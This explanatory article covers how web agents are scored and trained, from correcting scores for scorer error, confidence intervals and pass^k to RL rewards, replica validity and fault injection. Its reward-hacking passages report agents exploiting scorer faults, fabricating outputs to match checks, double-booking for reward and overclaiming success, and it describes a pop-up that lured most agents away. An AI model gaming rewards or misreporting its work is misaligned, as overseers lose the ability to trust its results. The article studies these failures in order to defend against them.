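Let $p$ be the share of attempts that really succeeded and $q$ the share that the scorer passed. Let $\alpha$ be the false-positive rate and $\beta$ the false-negative rate. The scorer passes a share $1-\beta$ of the real successes and a share $\alpha$ of the real failures, so

$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

Collecting the terms that contain $p$ gives $q = \alpha + p(1-\alpha-\beta)$, and therefore

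$$p = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Suppose a scorer has a 10% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate, and it passes ride-booking Agent A in 66% of attempts and Agent B in 52%.

$$p_A = \frac{0.66-0.10}{0.70} = 0.80 \qquad p_B = \frac{0.52-0.10}{0.70} = 0.60$$

Both agents are better than their recorded scores, and the real gap between them is 20 points instead of 14. If the scorer's error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, its errors shrink the gaps between agents but don't change their ranking.

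The correction is misleading when the agents make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose the tester measured those error rates on an older agent, and the scorer misses double bookings because it doesn't count trips. Agent A often fails by double booking, so the scorer passes 40% of A's failures. Agent B usually fails by choosing the wrong car, which the scorer always catches. The false-negative rate is still 20% for both agents.

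| In 100 attempts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 65 | 65 |
| Successes that the scorer passes | 52 | 52 |
| Failures that the scorer passes | 14 | 0 |
| Recorded score | 66% | 52% |
| "Corrected" with the older agent's error rates | 80% | 60% |

The two agents are equally good, and the correction has widened the false gap between them. To avoid this, the tester should label a sample of each agent's attempts and estimate its real success rate directly, as in the example with 1,000 attempts. This matters even more with model judges, which can favour agents built on the same model.

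High error rates also make the correction unstable. If $\alpha$ is 40% and $\beta$ is 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point change in the recorded score moves the estimate by ten points. If the two rates add up to 100%, the recorded score is the same however good the agent is, so the real rate can't be recovered from it.

Correcting the recorded score for wrong verdicts can give an impossible result, such as a success rate of −7% when the recorded score is 5% and the false-positive rate is 10%. Either chance skewed the sample or the measured error rates don't apply to this agent.

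The tester should remove or repair broken tasks before calculating either rate, because the formula counts them as real failures even though they don't measure the agent's performance.

### Why 46 and 43 successes are too close to rank

An agent's score is uncertain even if every verdict is correct, because the agent attempted only some of the tasks it might face and could do better or worse on another run. When Garg and colleagues launched REAL, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking completed 46 of the 112 tasks (41.07%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 43 (38.39%).

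The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of Claude's score is about 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction. Claude's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 32% to 50%, and Gemini's from 30% to 48%.

Comparing the two models task by task doesn't help here, although it can be more sensitive because some tasks are hard for both. The clearest result possible with these totals is that Claude passed three tasks that Gemini failed, and Gemini passed none that Claude failed. When two equally good agents differ on three tasks, the same agent passes all three a quarter of the time. A test would need about 5,000 tasks for each agent to have a good chance of detecting a gap this small.

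Garg and colleagues gave no error bars, reasoning that they ran every experiment on the entire benchmark. This is reasonable if a reader cares only about how those agents did on those 112 tasks in that run. But a reader who wants to know which model is better at using websites needs error bars, because that means generalising beyond those tasks.

Ten copies of the ride request with different addresses provide less information than ten unrelated tasks, because an agent that can't use the scheduling menu will fail every copy. For this reason, ServiceNow reports averages over task templates in WebArena Verified, along with 95% confidence intervals.

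### Success at least once and success every time

Running each task several times shows how consistent an agent is. If an agent has the same chance $p$ of success on every attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, then over $k$ attempts

$$P(\text{at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad P(\text{every time}) = p^k$$

| Chance of success per attempt | At least once in five | Every time in five |
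|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 95% | Over 99.99% | 77.4% |

Researchers often call success in at least one of k attempts pass@k, and success in all k attempts pass^k. For someone who relies on an agent to book a car every morning, pass^k is the relevant measure. Pass@k can show that the agent is capable of the task, but on a live site, five attempts to get one correct booking could leave the passenger with four unwanted cars.

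A tester has to count the results for each task separately, because an average score isn't enough to calculate either measure. Suppose two agents each average 50% over many tasks. One always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 50% on both measures. The other has an even chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, so over five attempts it succeeds at least once on 96.9% of the tasks and every time on 3.1%.

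Scoring errors build up over repeated attempts. If an agent never books the ride correctly but the scorer has a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts will pass. If an agent always succeeds but the scorer rejects 10% of its successes, only 59% of tasks will show five passes out of five. A scorer that is accurate enough for measuring an average success rate may therefore be too inaccurate for measuring whether any or all of several attempts succeed.

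### REAL's scores since launch

In the launch tests, all the models ran in the same baseline agent. o3 scored 34.82%, o3-mini 25.00% and DeepSeek V3 19.64%, all below Claude and Gemini. Garg and colleagues also tested other agent software. Anthropic's Computer Use agent had the best result, 42.90%, while OpenAI's equivalent reached 7.14%. GPT-4o scored about 14% in the baseline agent and 30% in Browser Use.

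People completed 96.42% of the tasks within three minutes each, with no advance information about the sites. Most tasks were therefore possible and clear enough to finish quickly.

A Stanford University database lists much higher scores on the benchmark from Garg and colleagues. The best is 74.73%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer ones have long since replaced. GPT-5 scored 61.80%. But the database also lists some of the launch models a second time, with very different results.

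| Model or agent | Launch score | Higher entry in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 41.07% | 71.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.39% | 67.82% |
| Anthropic Computer Use | 42.90% | 72.73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.50% | 44.44% |

Gemini's launch score is for an experimental version, so its two entries may refer to different models. The two Claude entries have the same model name, and sampling error can't plausibly explain the 31-point gap between them.

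The two Claude scores cover different sets of results. One attempt at each of the 112 tasks could give 80 successes (71.43%) or 81 (72.32%), but nothing in between, so 71.79% must come from a different number of attempts. The database has 233 tasks and doesn't explain why the second Claude score is so much higher. It releases results for each task, so a reader could compare the two entries on any tasks they share. If they share none, nobody can tell from these scores whether the agent improved.

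The human score of 96.42% comes from the 112 launch tasks, but the 74.73% entry may cover other tasks, so it would be wrong to call the difference between them the remaining gap.

*What is REAL Bench?*, published by the benchmark's developer, AGI, Inc., reports that the company's Agent-0 scored about 45% on REAL and that a later agent, AGI-0, scored 99.8% on 1,000 shopping tasks on one of the replicas. The difference between these scores doesn't measure progress on REAL, because REAL has 112 tasks on 11 sites and the later test covered only shopping on one site.

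### What to report with a score

The names on a leaderboard may not identify what was tested. Anyone who submits a run to REAL through the toolkit from AGI, Inc. supplies the run's name, and the Stanford database includes entries called "brassbunny" and "Update Eval". A useful report on the ride test would look more like this, with invented figures:

```
task set:           ride tests, version 2
                    108 possible tasks, 12 impossible
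attempts:           3 per task, none missing, 4 rerun after a server crash
agent:              model, date and settings; agent software and version
view and limits:    accessibility tree and screenshots; 40 steps; 10 minutes
site and scorer:    replica version 5, scoring code version 9
run dates:          2 to 4 March 2026

possible tasks:     227 of 324 attempts passed (70%)
                    95% interval 63% to 77%
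                    at least once 87%, every time 50%
impossible tasks:   27 of 36 attempts refused correctly (75%)

do-nothing agent:   0 of 120 tasks passed
scripted solution:  120 of 120 tasks passed
people:             115 of 120 tasks passed, 3 minutes each
scorer audit:       people overturned 3 of 60 passes and 6 of 60 failures
cost:               $0.40 per attempt, $0.57 per success
```

The task version, the number of attempts and any missing results should appear next to the score, so that a reader can tell whether two entries like Claude's cover the same test. The agent's software, settings and limits should appear there too, to show what else differed. A reader can't work out these details later from a model's name.

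The sample size for the interval is 108 tasks, because the three attempts at each task tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all 324 attempts as independent would give an interval of 65% to 75%, which is too narrow.

Some leaderboards already publish part of this. Scale Labs prints a margin of error beside each score. On its test of questions about software, Claude Opus 5 has 63.17 ± 5.01 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 59.95 ± 4.85, so the gap is smaller than either margin. Princeton University's *AssistantBench Leaderboard* runs 15 models in the same agent software, so the scores don't reflect differences in software. But it has only 33 tasks, so a gap of three points is about one task.

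The version of the scoring code matters as much as the version of the agent. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. *HAL*, Princeton University's collection of leaderboards, declared it solved after running Claude Opus 4.5 in different software and correcting some grading errors by hand. A score from before those changes would have poorly reflected what the model could do.

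Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the cost per verified success as well as per attempt, since a cheap agent that usually fails can cost more per completed booking than an expensive one. They also recommend reporting why agents failed. Among the 122 genuine failures in their audit, the most common cause, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". A harness could flag this without a model by checking for repeated actions between identical screenshots. Dong and colleagues haven't tested this method, and a tester should first compare the flags with human labels, because the screen may also stay the same when a ride site is slow to find a driver.

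## Using the verdict as a training reward

Developers can also use the verdict as a reward to train an agent through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. Wrong verdicts matter more here than in a test, because the agent learns from them.

### From eight verdicts to one update

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of GRPO into four steps.

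1. **Sample.** The agent makes several attempts at the request. They differ because the model chooses its actions partly at random.
2. **Score.** The scoring code or a model judge gives each attempt a reward.
3. **Compare.** Each reward becomes an advantage, which shows how far the attempt was above or below the group's average.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts the model so that actions from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions from the others less likely.

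The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent on live websites. GPT-4.1 judged each attempt after it ended, and its verdict was used as a reward. A typical training run needed 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545. After training, the agent completed 67.0% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web.

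Suppose an agent attempts the ride request eight times and succeeds three times. In one of the successes, it picks the pickup address from the site's list of suggestions. One of the five failures is a double booking. The table shows the advantages with correct verdicts and with each kind of wrong verdict.

| Attempts | All verdicts correct | Double booking wrongly rewarded | Address from the list wrongly rejected |
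|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes with a typed address | +1.29 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| One success with an address from the list | +1.29 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| One double booking | −0.77 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Four other failures | −0.77 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

In this one update, the two errors look about equally bad, since each pushes one attempt in the wrong direction by a similar amount. Over many updates, though, code that rejects addresses from the list teaches the agent to type the address, and it still books the right ride. If the code rewards double bookings, the agent has no reason to stop making them. It may even learn to press the button twice every time, because the second press earns the reward whenever the first fails to register.

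The effects of the two errors differ most on tasks that the agent almost never completes. If all eight attempts fail but the code accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and is the only behaviour that training reinforces. If only one attempt succeeds and the code rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

### What experiments show about the two errors

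In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty scoring code. When the code rejected correct answers in a common format, the models dropped the format and eventually reached about the same accuracy as with correct scoring. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an arbitrary number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct scoring.

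The "python" fault caused few false positives at first because the models rarely used the word. A low error rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee a low one during training, so the tester also needs to know whether the agent can learn to trigger the error.

Errors that occur at random are less dangerous. Rad and colleagues show that learning then depends on

$$J = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate and $\beta$ the false-negative rate. This is also the denominator of the formula for correcting a score. If $J$ is positive, the agent improves, but more slowly than with perfect verdicts. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In their programming experiments, false positives still did somewhat more harm than false negatives at the same $J$.

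A strict judge is therefore usually better for training than a lenient one. At the error rates measured with Browserbase's labels, the Universal Verifier rejects more than twice as many successful attempts as the original WebVoyager judge, but its $J$ is higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.28.

This evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of scorers for agents that carry out long tasks.

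### Rewarding the steps

When the only reward comes at the end, training treats every action in an attempt alike. If the agent enters the route and time correctly but wrongly books a Comfort ride, training discourages the correct actions too. Training encourages those same actions when they appear in successful attempts, so the effects largely cancel out, but this can take many attempts. Rewards for intermediate steps could speed up learning, but the agent can collect them without finishing the task.

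Suppose a developer gives the agent a reward of 0.1 each time it correctly enters the pickup, the destination or the time, and 0.1 each time it selects the XL. A correct booking with the right fare adds 1. An agent that completes the task in 13 steps scores 1.4. Another agent fills in the form in ten steps, then switches between the XL and the Comfort until it reaches the 40-step limit. It never books a ride, but it selects the XL 15 times and scores 1.8.

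*Lean4AgenticRL* and *OpenReward* each suggest part of a solution. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes step rewards for agents. An agent could satisfy a criterion about repeated attempts at a fix by running the same test over and over, so the researchers added step scores that can only lower the reward. *OpenReward* (2025) describes training a judge that uses tools. The judge is rewarded for using them only if its final verdict is correct. It searched too much without that condition, and too little when it received only a final reward.

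In the ride-booking task, an attempt without a correct booking and fare should score 0, whatever steps the agent completed. A successful attempt can start at 1 and lose 0.01 for each action that needlessly repeats or undoes an earlier one, up to 0.2 in total.

| Behaviour | First scheme | Repaired scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Books the XL in 13 steps and reports $57 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Keeps switching cars and never books | 1.8 | 0 |
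| Makes ten needless switches, then books the XL and reports $57 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The penalties apply only to successful attempts, because otherwise an agent that did nothing would score higher than one that tried and failed.

GRPO can magnify even a small penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven attempts score 1.00 and one scores 0.99, the lower-scoring attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only failure in the group. A developer can avoid this by using a version of GRPO that skips the division.

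The agent still learns nothing from the repaired scheme when all eight attempts fail. Yang and colleagues addressed this before reinforcement learning by training their agent to imitate 412 successful attempts collected from a much larger model.

### Training on recreated websites

Training needs many websites as well as many attempts. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, which uses a coding agent to build the websites. The agent, running GPT-5.2, receives screenshots of a real site and writes the pages, the server and a database of realistic data. It also writes scripts to start and reset the site, and a software interface for reading the site's data. It then opens the site in a browser, compares it with the screenshots, writes bug reports and fixes the bugs.

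This took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 per site on average, including the tasks, whereas a commissioned replica costs about $20,000. But the process failed for 39 of the 136 candidate sites, mostly because the startup script was missing or the task generation didn't work.

A language model writes about 50 tasks for each site and, for each task, a short program that finds the answer through the software interface. One task is to find the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio, and its price. The program runs the same search, which shows that the task is possible, and its result becomes the expected answer. The researchers report 7,400 tasks across 149 sites.

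Four graduate students reviewed a sample of 30 tasks. They could carry out 90% of the tasks as described but judged only 76% of the checks correct. Most often, a check was wrong because resetting the site had filled its database with different random data, leaving the stored answer out of date. Running the program again fixes this. Chae and colleagues call the checks a conservative but reliable foundation because they are deterministic, but a deterministic check with a wrong stored answer will repeat the same error every time.

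Some checks also accept any answer that contains the expected text, so an agent that reports 12 cats on a pet-adoption site passes when the right number is 2.

The researchers ran agents on the tasks, kept the attempts that passed and trained the models to imitate them, rather than using reinforcement learning. With this method, a false negative only removes a good example from the training data, while a false positive adds a bad one.

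They trained two small models on the 97 remaining sites, none of which were test sites. WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 tasks from WebArena. They excluded Online-Mind2Web tasks on sites that blocked agents, which left 220 tasks.

| Model | WebArena-Lite, before and after | Online-Mind2Web, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% → 13.9% | 13.2% → 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 12.7% | 11.4% → 24.6% |

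Both models improved on websites they had not trained on, but they still failed most tasks. Qwen3-4B's gain on Online-Mind2Web came almost entirely from medium-difficulty tasks, and it did slightly worse on the hard ones. LLaMA did almost as well on that benchmark (24.1%) after training on an existing web-agent dataset, though the researchers suspect that dataset overlaps with the test.

They also trained agents repeatedly on a copy of a single site, using WebArena's sites as stand-ins for real services. The agents kept improving, and they improved more than agents trained with an earlier method that used a model as the judge. A company that wants an agent for one ride-booking site could train it in a similar way, but VeriEnv's software interface excludes payment, so the company would have to add a check of the final purchase.

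Training on more sites also seems to help. VeriEnv's results generally rose with the number of sites. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that going from 10 environments to 80 produced gains that more attempts alone did not. Its largest model improved from 54.0% to 56.0% on WebArena, which was not part of the training. *CUA-Gym* also uses one coding agent to prepare the correct final state and another to write the scoring code without seeing the first agent's scripts. When a single agent did both, its scoring code tended to check for the procedure that agent had used, so it would reject a ride booked in a different way.

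### VeriCUA, a verifier that learns what to check

When a developer can't write a check for every task, another option is to train the judge. *VeriCUA*, the October 2026 paper on learned verification, uses two models, the Judge and the Probe, and trains only the Judge. The Judge reads the agent's actions and last screenshots, lists what success requires and marks each requirement as met, violated or unresolved. If any are unresolved and none is violated, it can send the unresolved ones to the Probe, at most twice, to look for evidence in the application.

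The Judge first learned from about 1,270 verifications by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, whose verdicts had matched the executable check (the benchmark's own scoring code). Reinforcement learning on 280 desktop tasks followed, with these rewards:

| Judge's verdict | Without using the Probe | After using the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

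Training compares verifications of different attempts. The Judge can't compare eight verifications of the same attempt, because the Probe may change the application while inspecting it.

These rewards discourage unnecessary inspections, but they can also discourage useful ones. Even if the Probe always found the right answer, using it would increase the expected reward only when the verdict from the screenshots had less than about an 82% chance of being right. Suppose one in ten ride attempts that look correct is a double booking. Passing them all without opening the list of trips gives an average reward of 0.83, while opening it every time gives 0.70, so a Judge trained this way on ride bookings would learn to skip the inspection and pass the double bookings too.

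| Share of verdicts that match the executable check | Desktop | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA, trained 4B Judge | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |
| Same model without training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with two examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% |

The Judge was trained only on desktop tasks, and training helped most on those. On the web tasks, which are closest to booking a ride, the trained Judge was hardly better than the untrained one and was wrong more than a third of the time.

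The researchers then used the verdicts to train an agent on 206 desktop tasks. Out of 280 tasks, the number it completed at least once in four attempts rose from 123 (43.9%) to 132 (47.1%). When the untrained Judge supplied the reward, it completed 128. On the 74 tasks left out of training, which involve several applications, the number rose from 13 to 17. These gains are small, and without a run that used the executable check as the reward, it's hard to say how much larger they could have been.

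During that training, the Judge requested an inspection only 4.3% of the time, and 18.6% of its verdicts disagreed with the executable check. Its false-negative rate was 4.6% and it left 0.4% of attempts unresolved, so it must have rewarded a failure in more than 13% of all attempts. The agent improved anyway, perhaps because it never learned to exploit those errors, though it might have in a longer run.

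### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when an agent learns behaviour in training that scores well without doing the task, even if nobody intended it. If double bookings earn rewards slightly more reliably than single ones, training will favour double bookings.

Many public benchmarks have faults that let an agent score well without completing the tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that an agent built to exploit such faults scored 100% on six agent benchmarks and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks. Garg and colleagues note that agents can game WebArena through shortcuts that don't exist on real sites. Chae and colleagues found a related fault in the earlier training method they compared with VeriEnv. The judge could reward a web agent for reaching a page that looked relevant but wasn't the one it needed.

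The clearest measurements of agents exploiting a reward during training come from programming. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early run, agents obtained existing solutions in 12.3% of attempts at one set of tasks, and these made up 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models on identical tasks and found that the one trained with reinforcement learning exploited the scoring much more often.

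A good check can prevent a hack from earning a reward. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent, trained with reinforcement learning, that accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It made up replacements and filled in the results it expected the scorer to look for, but the attempt scored 0.

### Keeping the reward honest

The first precaution is to keep the graded record and the scoring code out of the agent's reach. REAL doesn't do this by default, because it stores bookings in the browser, which an agent can control almost without restriction. Garg and colleagues manually verify entries for their public leaderboard, but nobody can do that for every attempt in a training run. They also offer REAL's rewards for training, where limiting the agent to actions a passenger could take matters even more than in a test.

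Moving the scoring code to a separate machine protects the code, but the agent can still falsify what the code checks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) recommends copying only the agent's expected output into a fresh environment and scoring it there. If the agent has written a false booking into the browser's storage, the copy will contain it too. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) sets the stricter rule of checking every requirement against evidence that the agent can't write. A ride site could meet this rule by storing bookings on a server that accepts them only through the booking form and keeps a log that the agent can't open.

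Developers should also keep some tasks and a second scorer out of training. If the training reward comes from a state check, the second scorer could be a model judge that reads the screenshots and the final message, and people could label a sample. If the training reward keeps rising while the second score stalls or falls, the agent has probably found a fault in the first scorer. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own attempts at the start and end of training, because these rates can change as the agent does.

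Requiring several judges of the same kind to agree reduces false positives, but the benefit is limited because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

One of the held-back tasks can be one that an agent can pass only by exploiting the scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test case that was like this by accident and exposed the runs that passed it. A ride test could include a request whose expected record names a car that the site doesn't offer. Any attempt that passes has gained access to the record or the scoring code. The developer should never use this task for training.

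Someone should regularly read a sample of the attempts that earned a reward. At the hack rates in *Maco-RL*, a random sample of ten attempts would include at least one hack about 73% of the time, and a random sample of ten rewarded attempts would include one more than 99% of the time. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which presents a model for command-line work, excludes confirmed hacks from training and uses them to improve the rules that block such behaviour.

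## Whether a score on a copied website predicts performance on the real one

When Garg introduced REAL, he argued that an agent that can do tasks on REAL's replicas should be able to do them on the actual websites. If he is right, a developer can test a ride agent on Udriver, the replica of Uber, and then release it on Uber.

The argument holds only if the replica requires the same skills as the original, ranks agents in the same order and gives the same success rate. A replica can meet some of these conditions and not others. Suppose Agent A books the right ride in 80% of attempts on the replica and Agent B in 60%, but on the live site they manage 50% and 40%. The replica scores put the agents in the right order, but a company that relied on them would expect Agent A to book the right ride for 80% of its passengers, when it would do so for only 50%.

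### The same agents on a copy and its original

A direct test would run the same agents on matching tasks on both sites. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) comes close. Yutori, which sells a web agent called Navigator, wrote tasks for the real Google Flights to resemble those on Noodle Flights, a replica. The success rates below are averages over several runs.

| Agent | Google Flights | Noodle Flights | Difference |
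|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 85.0% | −3.3 |
| Navigator | 85.0% | 81.7% | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 78.3% | 73.3% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.8% | 66.3% | −7.5 |

The four agents rank in the same order on both sites, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. The live benchmark has 100 tasks on five sites, or about 20 per site, so one task is worth about five points and each gap amounts to roughly one task. All four agents did slightly worse on the copy. Its tasks may be a little harder, but nothing here suggests that the copy inflates their scores.

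Scores depended far more on which website was tested than on whether it was a copy. Claude Sonnet 4.0 scored 78.3% on the live Google Flights site and 21.7% on the live Craigslist site. A good score on a copy of a flight site is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do well on a ride-booking site.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for phone apps in *MobileGym*. They trained a small agent in simulated apps and tested it on 59 tasks, both in the simulator and on a real phone. Training raised its success rate from 33.9% to 76.7% in the simulator and from 32.2% to 72.9% on the phone.

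The researchers chose most of these tasks because the agent had passed them at least some of the time in the simulator. They also tried 15 of the 189 tasks that it had nearly always failed there, and it failed all 15 on the phone. Favoring tasks the agent had passed in the simulator tends to exaggerate the simulated gain, which makes the match with the phone more convincing. But the agent attempted each task only once on the phone, so the trained agent's real success rate there could plausibly be from about 60% to 83%.

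Successful attempts took about a fifth more steps on the phone than in the simulator, so a step limit that is high enough for a replica may be too low for the original.

Neither comparison shows what happens when the agent confirms a booking. Yutori's flight tasks are searches, and Wu and colleagues left out eight tasks because they involved irreversible actions or account data that the phone couldn't reproduce. They would have left out ordering a car for the same reason.

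Training a model on a replica can also show whether skills carry over to the real site. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), researchers built replicas of four sites from WebVoyager, including Apple and GitHub, and trained a model on attempts at tasks there. Its success rate on the live sites was 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for a version without that training. The second version also trained on less data, so some of the gain may have come simply from having more data. Yutori saw similar improvements on Google Flights and its replica, Noodle Flights, after reinforcement learning that used only the replica for flight searches.

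So practice on a copy can teach skills that work on the original, at least for searching and for ordinary changes inside an app.

### Whether the ranking carries over

Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) gives results for eight agents on a set of live sites and a set of simulated ones, but the two sets have different tasks.

| Agent | Live sites | Simulated sites |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator n1.5 | 88.0% | 93.0% |
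| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| Navigator n1 | 72.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 55.0% |

Seven of the eight agents rank in the same order in both columns. The other, Navigator n1, ranks second on the simulated sites but fifth on the live ones. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the simulated sites and 11.5 points lower on the live ones. Navigator n1 had trained on at least one of the simulated sites, which may explain its high score there.

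For these eight agents, the rank correlation between the simulated and live sites is 0.86, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With so few agents, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.97, so the simulated sites could predict the live ranking very well or rather poorly.

The simulated sites also separate the best agents less clearly. The top six score within 7 points of each other on the simulated sites but are spread over 20 points on the live ones. Once most agents can complete nearly every task on a replica, their scores can't show which of them would do best on the original.

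Evidence from other kinds of agent test is mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collects published rank correlations between tests, including some between public and hidden tests. The correlation was 0.69 across 20 entries for a planning test, and −0.13 across 13 entries for an execution test, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45. These results are a reason not to assume that a ranking on one test will hold on another, though none of them compares a copied website with the real one.

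In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe their ranking of models on 934 tasks, which run on generated websites, as broadly consistent with other benchmarks. Their main example is a separate benchmark that puts three models in the same order. However, one of the three is a different version (GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.2), and three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. They say a formal correlation study was beyond the paper's scope.

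### Putting network faults back

A replica usually responds quickly and fails only when the tester makes it fail. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) measured how much agents depend on this speed and reliability by adding faults to WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager.

The tester places a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent's browser and the website. Websites normally encrypt their traffic, so the proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the site, which lets it read and change what passes between them. The tester also installs a certificate that makes the browser trust the proxy. Neither the agent nor the website needs any changes.

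A rule specifies which fault the proxy adds and when. For example, the proxy could replace the list of cars with an error page the first time the agent opens it. A passenger would refresh the page and continue booking.

The experiments used these faults:

- **Network error:** the page takes ten seconds and then shows a connection error.
- **Server error:** the site replies with error code 500.
- **Slow scripts:** the page appears, but the code behind its buttons arrives ten seconds late.
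- **Malicious pop-up:** a window offers free bitcoin and leads to another website.

With GPT-4o as the model, success rates fell sharply on all three benchmarks. Kara and colleagues then repeated the network and server tests, this time prompting the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, new prompt | Server error | Server error, new prompt |
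|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the agent averaged 12.6 steps without faults but only 3.2 with network errors, because it often gave up immediately and reported the task as impossible. The new prompt partly restored its success rate. On REAL, the prompt kept the agent working for as long as it had without faults, but the agent completed about four tasks with network errors instead of five.

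The WebVoyager results with the new prompt need checking because the paper's table shows a gain of 11 points for server errors, while its text gives 0.25%.

Slow scripts had little effect on scores on WebVoyager but lowered them more on the other two benchmarks. Live sites load many scripts, so delaying five of them may change nothing important, while a replica with only a few scripts can lose most of its buttons. The drop in score on a replica therefore does not predict the drop on the live site.

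The pop-up fooled nearly every agent. On REAL's 112 tasks, GPT-4o clicked the button in 109, GPT-OSS in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. Some agents then continued the task on the fake site, where one searched for a laptop. A ride agent that did this might type the passenger's home address into the fake site.

For REAL, Kara and colleagues used the benchmark's model judge instead of its localStorage check, and said the judge was more accurate. But that judge would miss a second XL ride, which an agent might book if an error page led it to press the request button twice.

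### Changing how the page responds

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the web pages but kept each task's instruction the same. They generated ten websites, including a ride-hailing service, and wrote 149 tasks. Eight models each attempted every task in seven settings.

Code checked several milestones in each task, such as reaching a page or filling in a form correctly. Each percentage below is the share of milestones passed, averaged across the eight models. These percentages include partial credit, so they are not the share of tasks completed.

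| Setting | What changes | Milestones passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Noise | The page's code contains decoys and broken-up text | 50% |
| Chaos | Text and buttons change size, angle or position | 46% |
| Failure | Actions fail at random, with a probability of 35% | 46% |
| Pop-up | Windows interrupt the task | 43% |
| Double click with a notice | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31% |
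| Double click without a notice | The same, but the agent has to work it out | 26% |

People passed every milestone in every setting and needed at most about three extra steps. With the unannounced double click, 96% of the agents' attempts included the same action at least twice in a row, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. Agents also became worse at recognising failure. In the double-click settings, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

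The largest drops come from requiring a double click to follow a link or press a button, which is the least realistic change because few commercial websites do this. A random failure rate of 35% is also much higher than a passenger would tolerate from a ride site. Pop-ups, however, are common, and they lowered the agents' scores by 11 points.

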